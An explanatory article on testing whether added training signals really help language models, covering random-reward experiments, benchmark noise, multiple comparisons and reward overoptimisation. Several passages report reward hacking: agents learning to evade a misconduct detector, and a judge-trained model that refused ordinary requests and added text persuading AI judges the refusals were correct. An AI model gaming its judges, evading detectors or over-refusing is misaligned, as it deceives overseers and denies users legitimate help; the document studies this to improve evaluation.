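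On average, random rewards push a token's probability up as much as down while it stays within those limits. Above the upper limit, only the downward pushes remain, and below the lower limit, only the upward ones do.

A token that starts at a probability of 0.02 has limits of 0.016 and 0.024, so clipping can correct it in both directions. A token that starts at 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02, but it can't pass the upper limit because no probability can exceed 1. Clipping can therefore push this token back up but never down. Over many updates, whatever the model already tends to do becomes more common.

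One of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habits is to write Python code in its solutions and make up the output, since it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH-500 answers. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, and the others 28.0%. After training on random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code. If both accuracies had stayed the same, this change would have raised the overall score to

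0.956 × 60.9% + 0.044 × 28.0% ≈ 59%

That is a gain of about 10 points, or nearly half of the 21.4 points. The estimate assumes that the model's success rate with code would be the same on the problems it used to solve in words.

Prompting the model to use code had a similar effect without training. When Shao and colleagues made every answer begin with "Let's solve this using Python", the score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%, but that of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8% to 15.2%. Rewarding the word "python" improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although it had ruined the arithmetic models of Egashira and colleagues. An uninformative reward can therefore help one model and harm another, depending on whether the habit it strengthens is useful.

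The model's use of code doesn't fully explain the gain. When Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the MATH-500 score rose as much as before. Rewarding the model for avoiding repetition also raised the score, so training may have strengthened several useful behaviours.

Shao and colleagues also switched clipping off. Random rewards then produced no improvement on average, although individual runs varied widely and some reached high scores. They presented clipping as a conjectured explanation for the improvement in 2025, and as their explanation in a revised version of the paper in February 2026.

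### Memorised test questions

Wu, Zhang and colleagues argue in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already been trained on the test problems. They gave Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, while Llama answered 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a more recent set of questions, neither model could reproduce the missing text of any problem.

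This is strong evidence of contamination, but a model that had memorised so many answers might be expected to start above 49.4%. It scored lower partly because of the chat template, the standard formatting placed around a user's question. The base model hadn't been trained on the template and did much worse with it. Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain from training only brought the model back to the score it could reach without the template.

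Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a related criticism of several studies, arguing that a trained model should at least beat the original model's score with standard prompts. In Shao and colleagues' own experiments, replacing the usual instruction with a paragraph of meaningless placeholder text ("Lorem ipsum") raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, to 68.8%. That gain is almost as large as the one from random rewards, though not every meaningless prompt helped.

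To remove contamination, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps and trained the model on them. Correct rewards produced steady gains, and the model eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained version. Random rewards made training unstable and gave at most a small improvement. Rewarding only wrong answers made performance collapse.

Wu and colleagues conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came mainly from recalling memorised answers. But the model assigned its next token a much lower probability on the new problems than on MATH-500, typically about 0.5 in the ten-step problems. The clipping limits for such a token are 0.4 and 0.6, so clipping would not favour it as it favours a token at 0.85. Shao and colleagues' explanation therefore also predicts little improvement on the new problems. The two explanations are partly compatible, since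 Wu and colleagues accept that clipping strengthens likely tokens and disagree mainly about whether those tokens represent habits or memorised answers.

### Model strength

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) reject both explanations in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. They calculate that the rest of the update was at least 17 times larger than the part due to clipping. That comparison doesn't rule out clipping as the cause, because small pushes in a constant direction add up over hundreds of updates, while large random pushes tend to cancel out. Their repeated runs are better evidence, because the score often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. This is hard to reconcile with the results from Shao and colleagues.

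Chen and colleagues argue that random rewards help models that are already strong on the training problems. They tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its MATH-500 score rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 updates, before training broke down. The model also improved with clipping. The weaker Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not improve similarly, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B stopped improving when the researchers trained it on harder problems.

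These results show that the effect isn't limited to Qwen, but they don't rule out contamination. Chen and colleagues report that both the distilled Llama's base model and the model it imitated were contaminated with MATH-500. Shao and colleagues found that the small Qwen model did improve on random rewards, but more slowly.

The theory behind the model-strength explanation is incomplete too. In a group of G answers, n of them right, random rewards lose on average

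n × (G − n) / G

of the credit that the right answers should have received. In a group of 16, the loss is 4 if 8 answers are right and 3 if 12 are right, so a stronger model loses less. But the loss is also 3 if only 4 answers are right. In every case it equals all the credit that correct rewards would have given. The formula can explain why random rewards disturb a strong model less, but not why they improve it.

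### Evidence from inside the model and from new problems

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorised answers inside Qwen2.5-Math-7B after training on uninformative rewards. When they restored some of the original weights in layers 18 to 20, accuracy on MATH-500 questions they classed as leaked fell from 98% to 86%, but accuracy on LiveMathBench did not change. They conclude that these layers trigger the recall of memorised answers.

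However, they classed a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards, which partly assumes the conclusion. The classification also seems unstable, because the original model scored 78% on these questions in the same experiment. In a more selective test, they weakened the suspected recall mechanism only when a detector signalled that the model was using it. This reversed 19 of the 128 improvements on MATH-500. Recall through these layers probably explains some of the gain, but the test doesn't show that it explains most of it.

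Contamination can't explain every case. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) generated new school arithmetic problems and trained successive versions of OLMo-2, an open model whose developers publish snapshots from throughout its training. In one version, from soon after the developers switched to more task-focused data, random rewards raised average accuracy by 26.8 points, from 13.5%. Most of this gain came from four of the eight runs, which reached 59% to 77.5%. The effect also varied widely across twelve versions from this stage of training, with average changes ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and only three above +10.

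Mao and colleagues also trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With one set of answers, the later version gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. With another set, the gains were 4.5 and 0.6. The number of right answers that happened to earn a reward was the same for both versions, so it can't explain the difference.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem. The best of 32 runs still raised accuracy on real problems from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Neither version contained a problem to solve, so training probably strengthened a general way of answering that the instruction brings out. The researchers accept that this change may be superficial, and that the model may, for example, only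 have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

Gupta and Joshi consider the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. It is still unclear whether clipping is necessary, and how much of Qwen's gain came from recall rather than useful habits. But in all the studies, the result depended heavily on what the model had learned before this training.

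### What a random-reward control measures

Whichever side of that dispute is right, the experiment shows developers that a gain after adding a signal may have little to do with the signal's content. Someone who had trained only on correct rewards would have seen a 29.1-point gain and credited it to the reward's ability to identify right answers. But training on random rewards gave a 21.4-point gain, and Mao and colleagues prove that independent random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so information in the reward can't have produced that gain.

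Training on random rewards can therefore serve as a control, much like a placebo in a drug trial:

29.1 − 21.4 = 7.7 points

By this estimate, only about a quarter of the gain is attributable to correctness. The estimate depends on several assumptions.

The two runs must differ only in the content of the reward, and the developer must compare them at a fair point in training. Random rewards took longer to raise the score than the other rewards did, so stopping earlier would have made correct rewards look more valuable. Results also vary by chance, so the developer needs to repeat both runs to get a reliable estimate.

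The subtraction also rests on the doubtful assumption that correct rewards produce the same 21.4-point improvement and then add to it. With correct rewards, the model used more code at first, then less as it got better at solving problems in words. Correct rewards might also have taught the model the required format and other useful habits even without clipping. In that case, 7.7 points would still be their advantage over random rewards in this experiment, but would understate how much correct rewards can improve the score on their own.

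Finally, the subtraction removes the effect of recall only if the model recalls memorised answers equally often after both kinds of training. If it recalls them more often after training on random rewards, 7.7 points underestimates how much correct rewards improved its reasoning.

The estimate also applies only to this model and test. Mao and colleagues trained an earlier version of OLMo-2 that solved 2.5% of their arithmetic problems before training. Correct rewards raised its accuracy by 79.5 points on average and random rewards by 4.3, so the same subtraction gives an estimate of 75.2 points for correctness.

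Training with correct rewards produced a score 15.3 points higher than training with rewards for putting a result in a box, which estimates what correct rewards add beyond teaching the format. The score was also 9.7 points higher than that of the untrained model with its meaningless prompt, which estimates what training adds beyond a lucky change of prompt. The reward for wrong answers is a poor control for correctness, because wrong answers close to the right ones still contain some information about what is correct.

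A summary of the 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using such controls and testing several families of models. A developer who adds a detector to an existing reward can apply the same idea by keeping the main reward unchanged and shuffling the detector's scores among the answers. The shuffled scores have the same range and average but no longer depend on each answer's content. If the validation score rises as much with shuffled scores as with real ones, the rise is no evidence that the detector's judgements helped.

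## Gains too small to tell from chance

A comparison with a control run is only useful if the difference between the runs is larger than chance would produce. Many published gains in mathematical reasoning did not meet that standard. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) retested recent models under uniform conditions and found that most of the models trained with reinforcement learning from one popular starting model were not clearly better than that starting model.

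Much of the problem comes from small tests. The 2024 edition of AIME has 30 questions, so one answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model can get a different score each time it takes the test. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models on the test 20 times each, changing only the seed for generating answers, and scores varied by up to 15 points. Developers had reported scores averaged over 1 to 64 attempts per question, using different software and settings.

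For the new comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues used the same software and type of computer for every model and averaged ten runs on the smallest tests. The table shows results for some of the models trained from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with the standard deviation between runs.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.7% ± 4.8 | 22.3% ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9% ± 6.0 | 21.3% ± 4.2 |
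| Open-RS2 | 31.3% ± 7.7 | 22.7% ± 5.6 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7% ± 4.6 | 24.7% ± 6.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0% ± 6.6 | 30.3% ± 4.3 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several tests, but in the re-evaluation none of the three models was significantly better than the starting model. DeepScaleR did improve, both on these tests and on others. In a separate check, one Open-RS model's score on AIME 2024 varied by up to 8 points between computing clusters with different hardware.

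Scores vary less on larger tests, but small gains can still be due to chance. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. They tested 12 combinations of model, tools and settings ten times each. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. The variation persisted when they set the temperature to zero, which should make a model always choose its most likely next token. They warn that a gain of 2 or 3 points in a single run may be noise.

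### The standard error of a gain

Suppose a developer adds a signal and the model's score on 500 questions rises from 70% to 72%. The standard error of that gain measures how far it would typically fall from the true gain if the developer repeated the test with new questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual formulas. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, the standard error would be

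√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500 + 0.72 × 0.28 / 500) ≈ 2.9 points

By convention, a gain is statistically significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is 5.6 points here. If the signal had no effect, a difference that large in either direction would occur by chance 5% of the time.

But both versions answered the same questions, so the developer can compare them question by question. Most questions are easy for both or hard for both, and these cancel out. Suppose the new version gets 30 questions right that the old one got wrong, and gets 20 wrong that the old one got right. The standard error is then

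√((30 + 20) / 500 − 0.02²) / √500 ≈ 1.4 points

Pairing halves the standard error without adding questions, but the gain is still not significant because its 95% confidence interval, −0.8 to +4.8 points, includes zero. The 50 changed answers split 30 to 20, and 50 tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 20% of the time.

This result is not evidence that the signal is worthless, because the test has little power. Power is the chance that a test will find a real effect significant. If the true gain is 2 points, 500 questions will reveal it only about 29% of the time. Miller's formula gives the number of questions needed for 80% power:

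n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.0996 / 0.02² ≈ 1,950

Here 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, and 0.0996 is the variance of the change per question. Without pairing, the developer would need about 8,100 questions. The required number is inversely proportional to the square of the gain, so detecting a 1-point gain takes about four times as many questions as detecting a 2-point gain. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) describes a comparison whose ranking changed when the test grew from 36 examples to 500.

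The example also assumes that pairing helps more than it usually does. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually about as large as the standard error of a single model's score. For a score of 70% on 500 questions, that is 2.0 points. With an error that large, about 105 answers would have changed instead of 50, and the developer would need about 4,100 questions. Two versions of one model may agree more often than a typical pair, but the developer can only find out by counting the changed answers.

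### More questions or more answers

Two kinds of luck affect a test score. The test might happen to contain questions that suit one version, and a version might happen to give better answers than usual. Asking every question several times and averaging the results reduces only the second kind of luck.

Wang found that random variation in a model's answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH-500, the standard error from the choice of questions is typically less than half the standard error from the answers. If it is exactly half in the example, the questions account for a fifth of the variance. With ten answers per question, the variance falls to 0.2 + 0.8/10 = 28% of its original value, and the standard error falls from 1.4 to about 0.75 points, so a 2-point gain would be significant. About 550 questions with ten answers each would give the same power as 1,950 questions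 with one answer each. Using the smaller set takes more computing, but the developer has 1,400 fewer questions to write.

Wang shows the benefit of averaging by comparing two training runs on SWE-bench Verified. With one answer per question, one run led by 1.7 standard errors. Averaging over five consecutive saved versions of each model raised the lead to 3.5 standard errors.

However, repeating the same 30 questions can't show how a model would do on 30 others. The standard deviations in the AIME table include only random variation in the models' answers. DeepScaleR's lead on AIME 2024 could therefore partly reflect that year's questions, and its gains on other tests are better evidence that it improved.

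Lowering the temperature is a poor way to reduce noise. It changes the model's behaviour, and Miller shows that it can also increase the variance that comes from the choice of questions. Suppose a model gets one true-or-false question right 60% of the time and another 40% of the time. At a temperature of zero, it always gets the first right and the second wrong, so its score depends more on which of them is in the test. In Miller's own example, the variance between questions triples.

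### Choosing the best of several signals

Developers seldom try only one signal. Suppose they try ten that are all worthless, and the measured gains have independent errors of 1.4 points. The largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the best signal will show an average gain of

1.54 × 1.4 ≈ 2.2 points

The original gain of 2 points is therefore about what a developer should expect from the best of ten useless signals. Each signal also has a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant gain, so the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

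In practice, the errors in the ten gains are not independent, because the developer compares all ten versions with the same baseline. Suppose the baseline and each version have separate errors of 1.0 point, which again gives each difference an error of 1.4. The baseline's error raises or lowers all ten gains by the same amount, so it doesn't affect which one is largest. The best signal's average gain is then 1.54 × 1.0, or about 1.5 points, and the chance of at least one false success falls to about 14%.

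The false successes also tend to occur together. If the baseline happened to score 2 points below its true level, at least one worthless signal would look significant about 92% of the time, and on average two of the ten would. If several unrelated signals seem to work, the developer should test the baseline again.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much error such comparisons share. They had language models rewrite their own instructions and scored each rewrite against the current version. Between 44% and 60% of the error variance was specific to the individual rewrite, close to the half assumed above. *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a study of automated model selection, found that picking the model with the best test score inflated accuracy by 0.27 points, while a simple formula that ignores shared errors gave a bound of 1.30. Part of the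 difference is that the study measured inflation against an already well-chosen model rather than an average one.

Selection still helps if some signals are better than others. Hu and Tang use a standard result under which the share of the winner's measured lead that is real, on average, is

variance of true effects / (variance of true effects + variance of individual errors)

If the true effects of ten signals and their individual measurement errors both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will appear to beat the average signal by about 2.2 points, but only half of that lead, about 1.1 points, will be real. When the developer tests the winner again, its score will usually drop, but not all the way to the average. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which used language models to design learning algorithms, re-tested a group of winning algorithms and found that they scored lower on 7 of 9 tasks.

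The simplest correction for multiple comparisons is Bonferroni's, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten signals, each needs a p-value (the chance of a result at least that extreme if the signal does nothing) below 0.5%. In the example, this raises the gain needed for significance from 2.8 to 4.0 points. The correction keeps the chance of any false success below 5% even when the signals share a baseline. It also reduces power, so detecting a true gain of 2 points 80% of the time now takes about 3,300 questions. Holm's method gives the same protection with less loss of power. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/10, the next with 5%/9, and so on, and stops at the first one that fails. Either correction has to count every signal the developer tried, including unreported ones.

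Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained 20 variants of DPO with five seeds each and applied Bonferroni's correction to the results. The best variant scored 53.9% on school maths problems, 4.1 points above ordinary DPO, with a p-value of 0.013, which would be significant in a single comparison. But if 19 variants with no real effect were tested independently, at least one would have a p-value that low more than a fifth of the time. Bonferroni's correction lowered the threshold to 0.0026, which the best variant did not meet. The only significant difference was for a variant that scored 11.5 points lower than ordinary DPO. Five runs per variant gave the study limited power, so the best variant may still be better than ordinary DPO, but it needs to be tested again on its own with new runs.

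### Reusing a validation set

The selection problem remains when a developer tries signals one at a time but keeps using the same questions. Suppose the developer tests a series of worthless changes and keeps each version that beats the best score so far. If every version's score has an error of 1.0 point, the best score will rise by about 1.6 points after 10 changes and 2.5 points after 100, even though the model hasn't improved.

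Hu and Tang studied this in a preregistered experiment. In each of 20 rounds, a small Qwen model received four rewrites of its instruction and adopted the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed set of selection questions. They also scored the instructions on 600 questions not used for selection. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 selection questions, depending on the task and model, and 1 to 5 points too high with 256.

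An existing prompt optimiser, GEPA, had the same problem in the researchers' tests. When it started from a program it had already optimised and had 16 validation questions, it reported gains of 25 points on each of two tasks, but the true gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 questions, it reported gains of 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the true gains were 0.8 and 1.9. These reported gains are based on the scores GEPA uses to choose between programs. The gains its developers had published came from separate test sets.

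Requiring stronger evidence before each change did not help. When Hu and Tang required every rewrite to pass a significance test, the models ended 7.4 and 12.3 points worse on one task than models that had kept any rewrite that scored higher. The selection sets were so small that the test rejected many real improvements. Two other acceptance rules also did not improve the final results.

A better approach is to keep changes that look promising during development and measure the overall gain separately. Hu and Tang scored the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions, which removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. That error is far too large to confirm a gain of 2 points, so a developer would need to reserve more questions.

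### Questions that come in groups

The formulas so far assume that the questions are independent, but many tests ask several questions about one passage or contain many versions of one problem. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get all the questions about it wrong. Statisticians call such groups clusters. With m questions in each group, the standard error grows by a factor of

√(1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

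where ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. Suppose the 500 questions consist of 100 passages with five questions each, and ρ is 0.3 for the changes between the two versions. The factor is √2.2, so the standard error rises from 1.4 to 2.1 points. The number of questions needed for 80% power rises from 1,950 to about 4,300.

Miller reports real cases with larger factors. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error of a Claude model's score was 0.44 points when the questions were treated as independent and 1.34 points when the calculation accounted for questions sharing a passage.

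Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested how much the choice of questions matters when the total stays at 100. In one maths benchmark, each problem is a template filled in with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of a model's score was 2.7 points with one problem from each of 100 templates, and 9.2 points with ten problems from each of ten templates. A developer who ignored the templates would not notice the difference, because the ordinary 95% interval was about equally wide in both cases. That interval contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates, but only 51% of the time with ten.

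Grouping isn't always this serious. Qiu found a typical ρ of only about 0.03 in SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come from 12 software projects. Drawing 40 tasks from two projects instead of the whole set raised the standard deviation by about a quarter.

### Small tests and the normal approximation

Most of these calculations assume that errors in the average score follow a normal distribution. The central limit theorem justifies this when there are many independent questions, and Miller relies on it. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, accept its use for tests with thousands of questions but argue that it fails on tests with fewer than a few hundred.

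In a simulation of 80,000 test results for models whose true accuracy was known, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time on tests with 100 questions, and less often on smaller tests. The problem is most obvious for scores near 0% or 100%. If a model answers all 30 questions correctly, its estimated standard error is zero, so the interval contains only 100%. The Wilson interval, a formula designed for proportions, runs from 89% to 100%.

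Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for a single score and Bayesian methods for more complicated comparisons. Their main simulations somewhat favour the Bayesian methods, because they drew the true accuracies from the distribution those methods assume. When they changed that distribution, the Bayesian intervals generally still did at least as well as the usual ones. The safer methods need almost no extra computing, so there is little reason not to use them on a small test.

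The choice of interval method matters less for scores near the middle of the scale. For 9 right answers out of 30, the usual interval is 14% to 46% and Wilson's is 17% to 48%. Both intervals are far too wide to detect a gain of a few points.

For a paired comparison, the number of changed answers matters more than the number of questions, so even a test with 500 questions can be too small for the normal approximation. In the main example, 50 answers change, and the gain isn't significant under either the normal approximation (p = 0.16) or the exact coin-toss test (p = 0.20). If only five of the 500 answers changed, all from wrong to right, the normal approximation would give a p-value of 0.025, which counts as significant. But a fair coin lands the same way five times in a row 6% of the time, so the gain isn't significant under the exact test.

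### Luck in training

A larger test measures one trained model more precisely, but it can't show what would have happened with another training seed. Suppose the true accuracy of each version varies between training runs with a standard deviation of 1 point. If the developer trains each version once, the standard error of the gain becomes

√(1.4² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.0 points

Even with unlimited questions, the uncertainty in the measured gain would not fall below 1.4 points. To reduce it further, the developer has to train both versions several times. Significance tests on the questions alone can show only whether these two particular models differ. Wang compared models that differed only in their training seed. On one question-answering test, more pairs differed significantly than luck in the questions and answers would explain, while on another, fewer did.

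*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* describes a lucky run. In this 2026 study, researchers trained small models to use websites, and one model seemed to improve significantly with reinforcement learning. The gain no longer looked credible once they grouped the attempts by task. When they repeated the training with six seeds, the success rate averaged 49.7%, compared with 49.1% for the original model.

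The number of runs a developer needs depends on how much the runs vary, which is hard to estimate from a few of them. Li found a standard deviation of 0.6 points for ordinary DPO from three seeds in one experiment, and 2.3 points from five seeds in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point gain, a developer would need about two runs of each version if the first figure is right, and about 20 if the second is. On two of the eight tasks in *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for simulated robots, the confidence interval was wider with 20 seeds than with 3, because the first three runs happened to give similar results.

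Repeated runs are also useless if they aren't really different. After the first experiments, Li discovered that a software bug had stopped the seed from affecting much of the training, so the repeated runs had produced identical results. Li fixed the bug and ran checks with new seeds. A standard deviation of exactly zero between training runs is a reason to look for such a bug.

Pairing runs by seed can also help. *PolicyLong* (2026) compared two ways of preparing training data for long documents, using the same three seeds for both. The average gain was 1.67 points, and it varied so little between the three pairs that the 95% interval ran from 1.19 to 2.14. Three pairs can be enough when the gain is this consistent. The interval accounts for chance variation in training but not in the choice of test questions.

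### Significant gains that don't carry over

A gain can pass all these tests and still not appear on new data. Hochlehnert and colleagues re-tested LIMR, a model trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. It scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for the original model, a difference of more than six standard errors over repeated runs. On AIME 2025, LIMR scored 7.8% and the original model 8.7%. Oat-Zero, another model trained from the same starting point, gained 7.3 points on the 2024 test and 0.1 on the 2025 test. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older test, though contamination could also have contributed. Both models improved by at least 10 points on a larger set of olympiad problems, so the training had some wider benefit.

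If a gain comes from a shortcut, adding more data from the same source only makes the gain look more certain. In the invented scanner example, the 15-point gain in the validation hospital is about 6 standard errors with 500 patients and almost 13 with 2,000, but accuracy in the other hospital still falls.

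## How to test whether an added signal helped

Suppose a developer trains an AI agent with a penalty for every output that a misconduct detector flags. On held-out tasks like those in training, the share of flagged outputs falls from 8% to 2%. The agent may behave better, or it may have learned to evade the detector. The improvement may also be limited to familiar tasks, or be partly luck. No single test separates these explanations, but the developer can check them in order.

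| Step | What it can rule out | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| State the target and the smallest gain that matters | Choosing the measure after seeing the results | Planning time |
| Reserve an independent measure | Exploited errors in the signal | Human labels |
| Train without the signal and with a shuffled one | Gains that don't depend on the signal's content | Extra training runs |
| Vary the signal's weight | A weight that does more harm than good | Runs at each weight |
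| Test on data that differ in known ways | Shortcuts | New labelled data |
| Compare groups and tasks | Harm hidden by an average | Larger samples |
| Release in stages | Failures that appear only in real use | Delay, and risk to the first users |

### Setting the target in advance

Before training, the developer should write down the target, how to measure it, and the smallest gain that would justify the signal. For the agent, this could be a fall of at least three percentage points in the misconduct rate, as judged by human auditors. A developer who skips this step can easily start treating the fall in flags as the goal.

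The developer can also preregister the plan. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) proposes a template for behavioural experiments on language models, most of which suits a test of an added signal. It covers the main outcome, the statistical test, the decision rule, exact model versions and prompts, the treatment of malformed answers, and the history of pilot tests. To show how much such choices matter, Vaccaro measured anchoring, the pull of an arbitrary number on an estimate, in 2,430 versions of an experiment. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive.

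Vaccaro argues that cheap, quick experiments worsen the problem preregistration is meant to address, because a researcher can keep trying until something works. This is a reply to some researchers who object that preregistration is pointless when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro accepts that a plan takes effort and may commit researchers to an analysis they later regret, but allows changes if they disclose them.

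A plan is also misleading if the researcher has already searched for a set-up that works and registers only that one. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, suggest running the registered analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards, since nobody can have tuned the set-up for it. They tested this on two tasks with no real effect to find, one of which was detecting AI-written text in peer reviews from 2020. Seven set-ups had produced a false effect on an earlier model, and six of them did not produce it on the first new one.

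Some of those false effects were probably luck, because a shift of only three points counted as an effect. A developer can use the same idea by repeating a successful comparison on the next base model, though this requires waiting for that model and doing more training runs. However, a signal that fails on the new model may still have helped the old one.

*Strangers to Themselves* (2026), a study of language models' self-descriptions, shows how specific a plan can be. Before scoring the final test data, the researchers committed to 13 predictions and to the wording they would use if any failed. Nine of the predictions held exactly.

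### An independent measure

For the agent, the independent measure is a human audit. The auditors should not know which version wrote an output or whether the detector flagged it. Human audits are expensive, so developers often use a stronger language model instead, but it may miss the same problems the signal misses.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b. They then trained chat models on the small judges' scores and used the larger judge as the independent check. When the small judges scored answers without reasoning first, the check worked, because the larger judge's score eventually fell while the training score kept rising. When the small judges reasoned first, both scores rose.

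The researchers then read about 100 answers from one model trained with a reasoning judge. The model was refusing ordinary requests and adding text that persuaded judges the refusal was correct. It also won about 90% of its creative-writing comparisons on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1. Both deceived judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, are OpenAI models, which may be one reason they shared the weakness. The small judges had also been trained on gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, and policies trained with judges that lacked this training did not fool gpt-oss-120b. A measure is therefore less independent of a signal that was built from its outputs.

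Adding judges helps less than you would expect from their number. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates that a panel of nine language models provided as much information as about 2.2 independent judges. The nine models were all wrong on the same 5.1% of items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on less than 0.1%.

Ignoring this overlap can make a chance result look significant. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges each compared the same 100 pairs of answers. Counting their 1,000 votes as independent gave a significant difference of 2.03 standard errors, but counting each pair once gave 1.52, which is not significant.

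Human audits can also be wrong. In *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026) had people review 1,025 answers from a customer-support agent built at the company T-Tech. In 139 of the answers, reviewers flagged currency symbols that were correct until the reviewing software garbled them. Developers should therefore check some of the auditors' verdicts too.

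### Comparison runs and what to report

The developer needs at least three sets of training runs that differ only in the signal. The first has no penalty, the second has the real penalty, and the third has a penalty based on the detector's scores after they are shuffled among the outputs. The third set is a control, like the random rewards in the maths experiments. With five seeds per set, that makes 15 runs. A developer can start with a smaller model to save money, but the result may not hold for the larger one.

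Comparing a new system with the old one takes less work, but it reveals little about the signal's effect if other things changed too. Stoianov and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of their final trial, which compared an old scripted bot with an agent that had a new model, knowledge base and tools.

Gupta and Joshi turned the lessons of their survey into a reporting checklist for training on automatic rewards. It asks developers to report:

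- a trusted measure of correctness beside the training reward
- results for both the final version and the best saved version, with the variation between seeds
- results with random rewards and with rewards for format alone
- results for more than one family of models, including on tests published after their training data was collected
- the grader's error rates on the model's own outputs, at the start and end of training

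The last item matters because a grader can become less accurate as the model improves. In one cited study, a grader rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a stronger model's. The checklist is a proposal, and many published results don't meet it. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used Qwen models, so there is much less evidence about other model families.

### Varying the weight

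The developer should next train the agent with several penalty weights, starting from zero, and plot the flag rate against the misconduct rate found by auditors. If both rates fall as the weight increases, the penalty is probably helping. If flags keep falling while misconduct levels off or rises, a heavier penalty is mostly teaching the agent to avoid the detector.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made influential early plots of this kind. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people and trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgements. As they optimised answers for a proxy, the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. When they picked the best of n answers, the gold score followed

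gold score = d × (α − β × d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, α sets the initial gain and β sets how quickly it fades. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, for example, the gold score peaks at 1.0 when d is 2 and returns to zero when d is 4. They chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve. There, a KL penalty had much the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early.

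How far a developer can safely optimise depends on the data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an approximate ceiling on the true gain:

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(p × M)))

Here σ is the spread in the quality of answers, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds log(p × M), moving further from the starting policy can't raise the ceiling, but it can exploit more of the proxy's errors. Extra data raises the ceiling slowly. Increasing p × M from 1,000 to 10,000 raises its logarithm from 6.9 to 9.2 and the ceiling by only about 15%. The predicted relationship explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the experiments, though a 70-billion-parameter reward model again replaced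 people.

The curve may rise and then fall, but *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes other possible shapes, including steady improvement and immediate decline. For example, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm.

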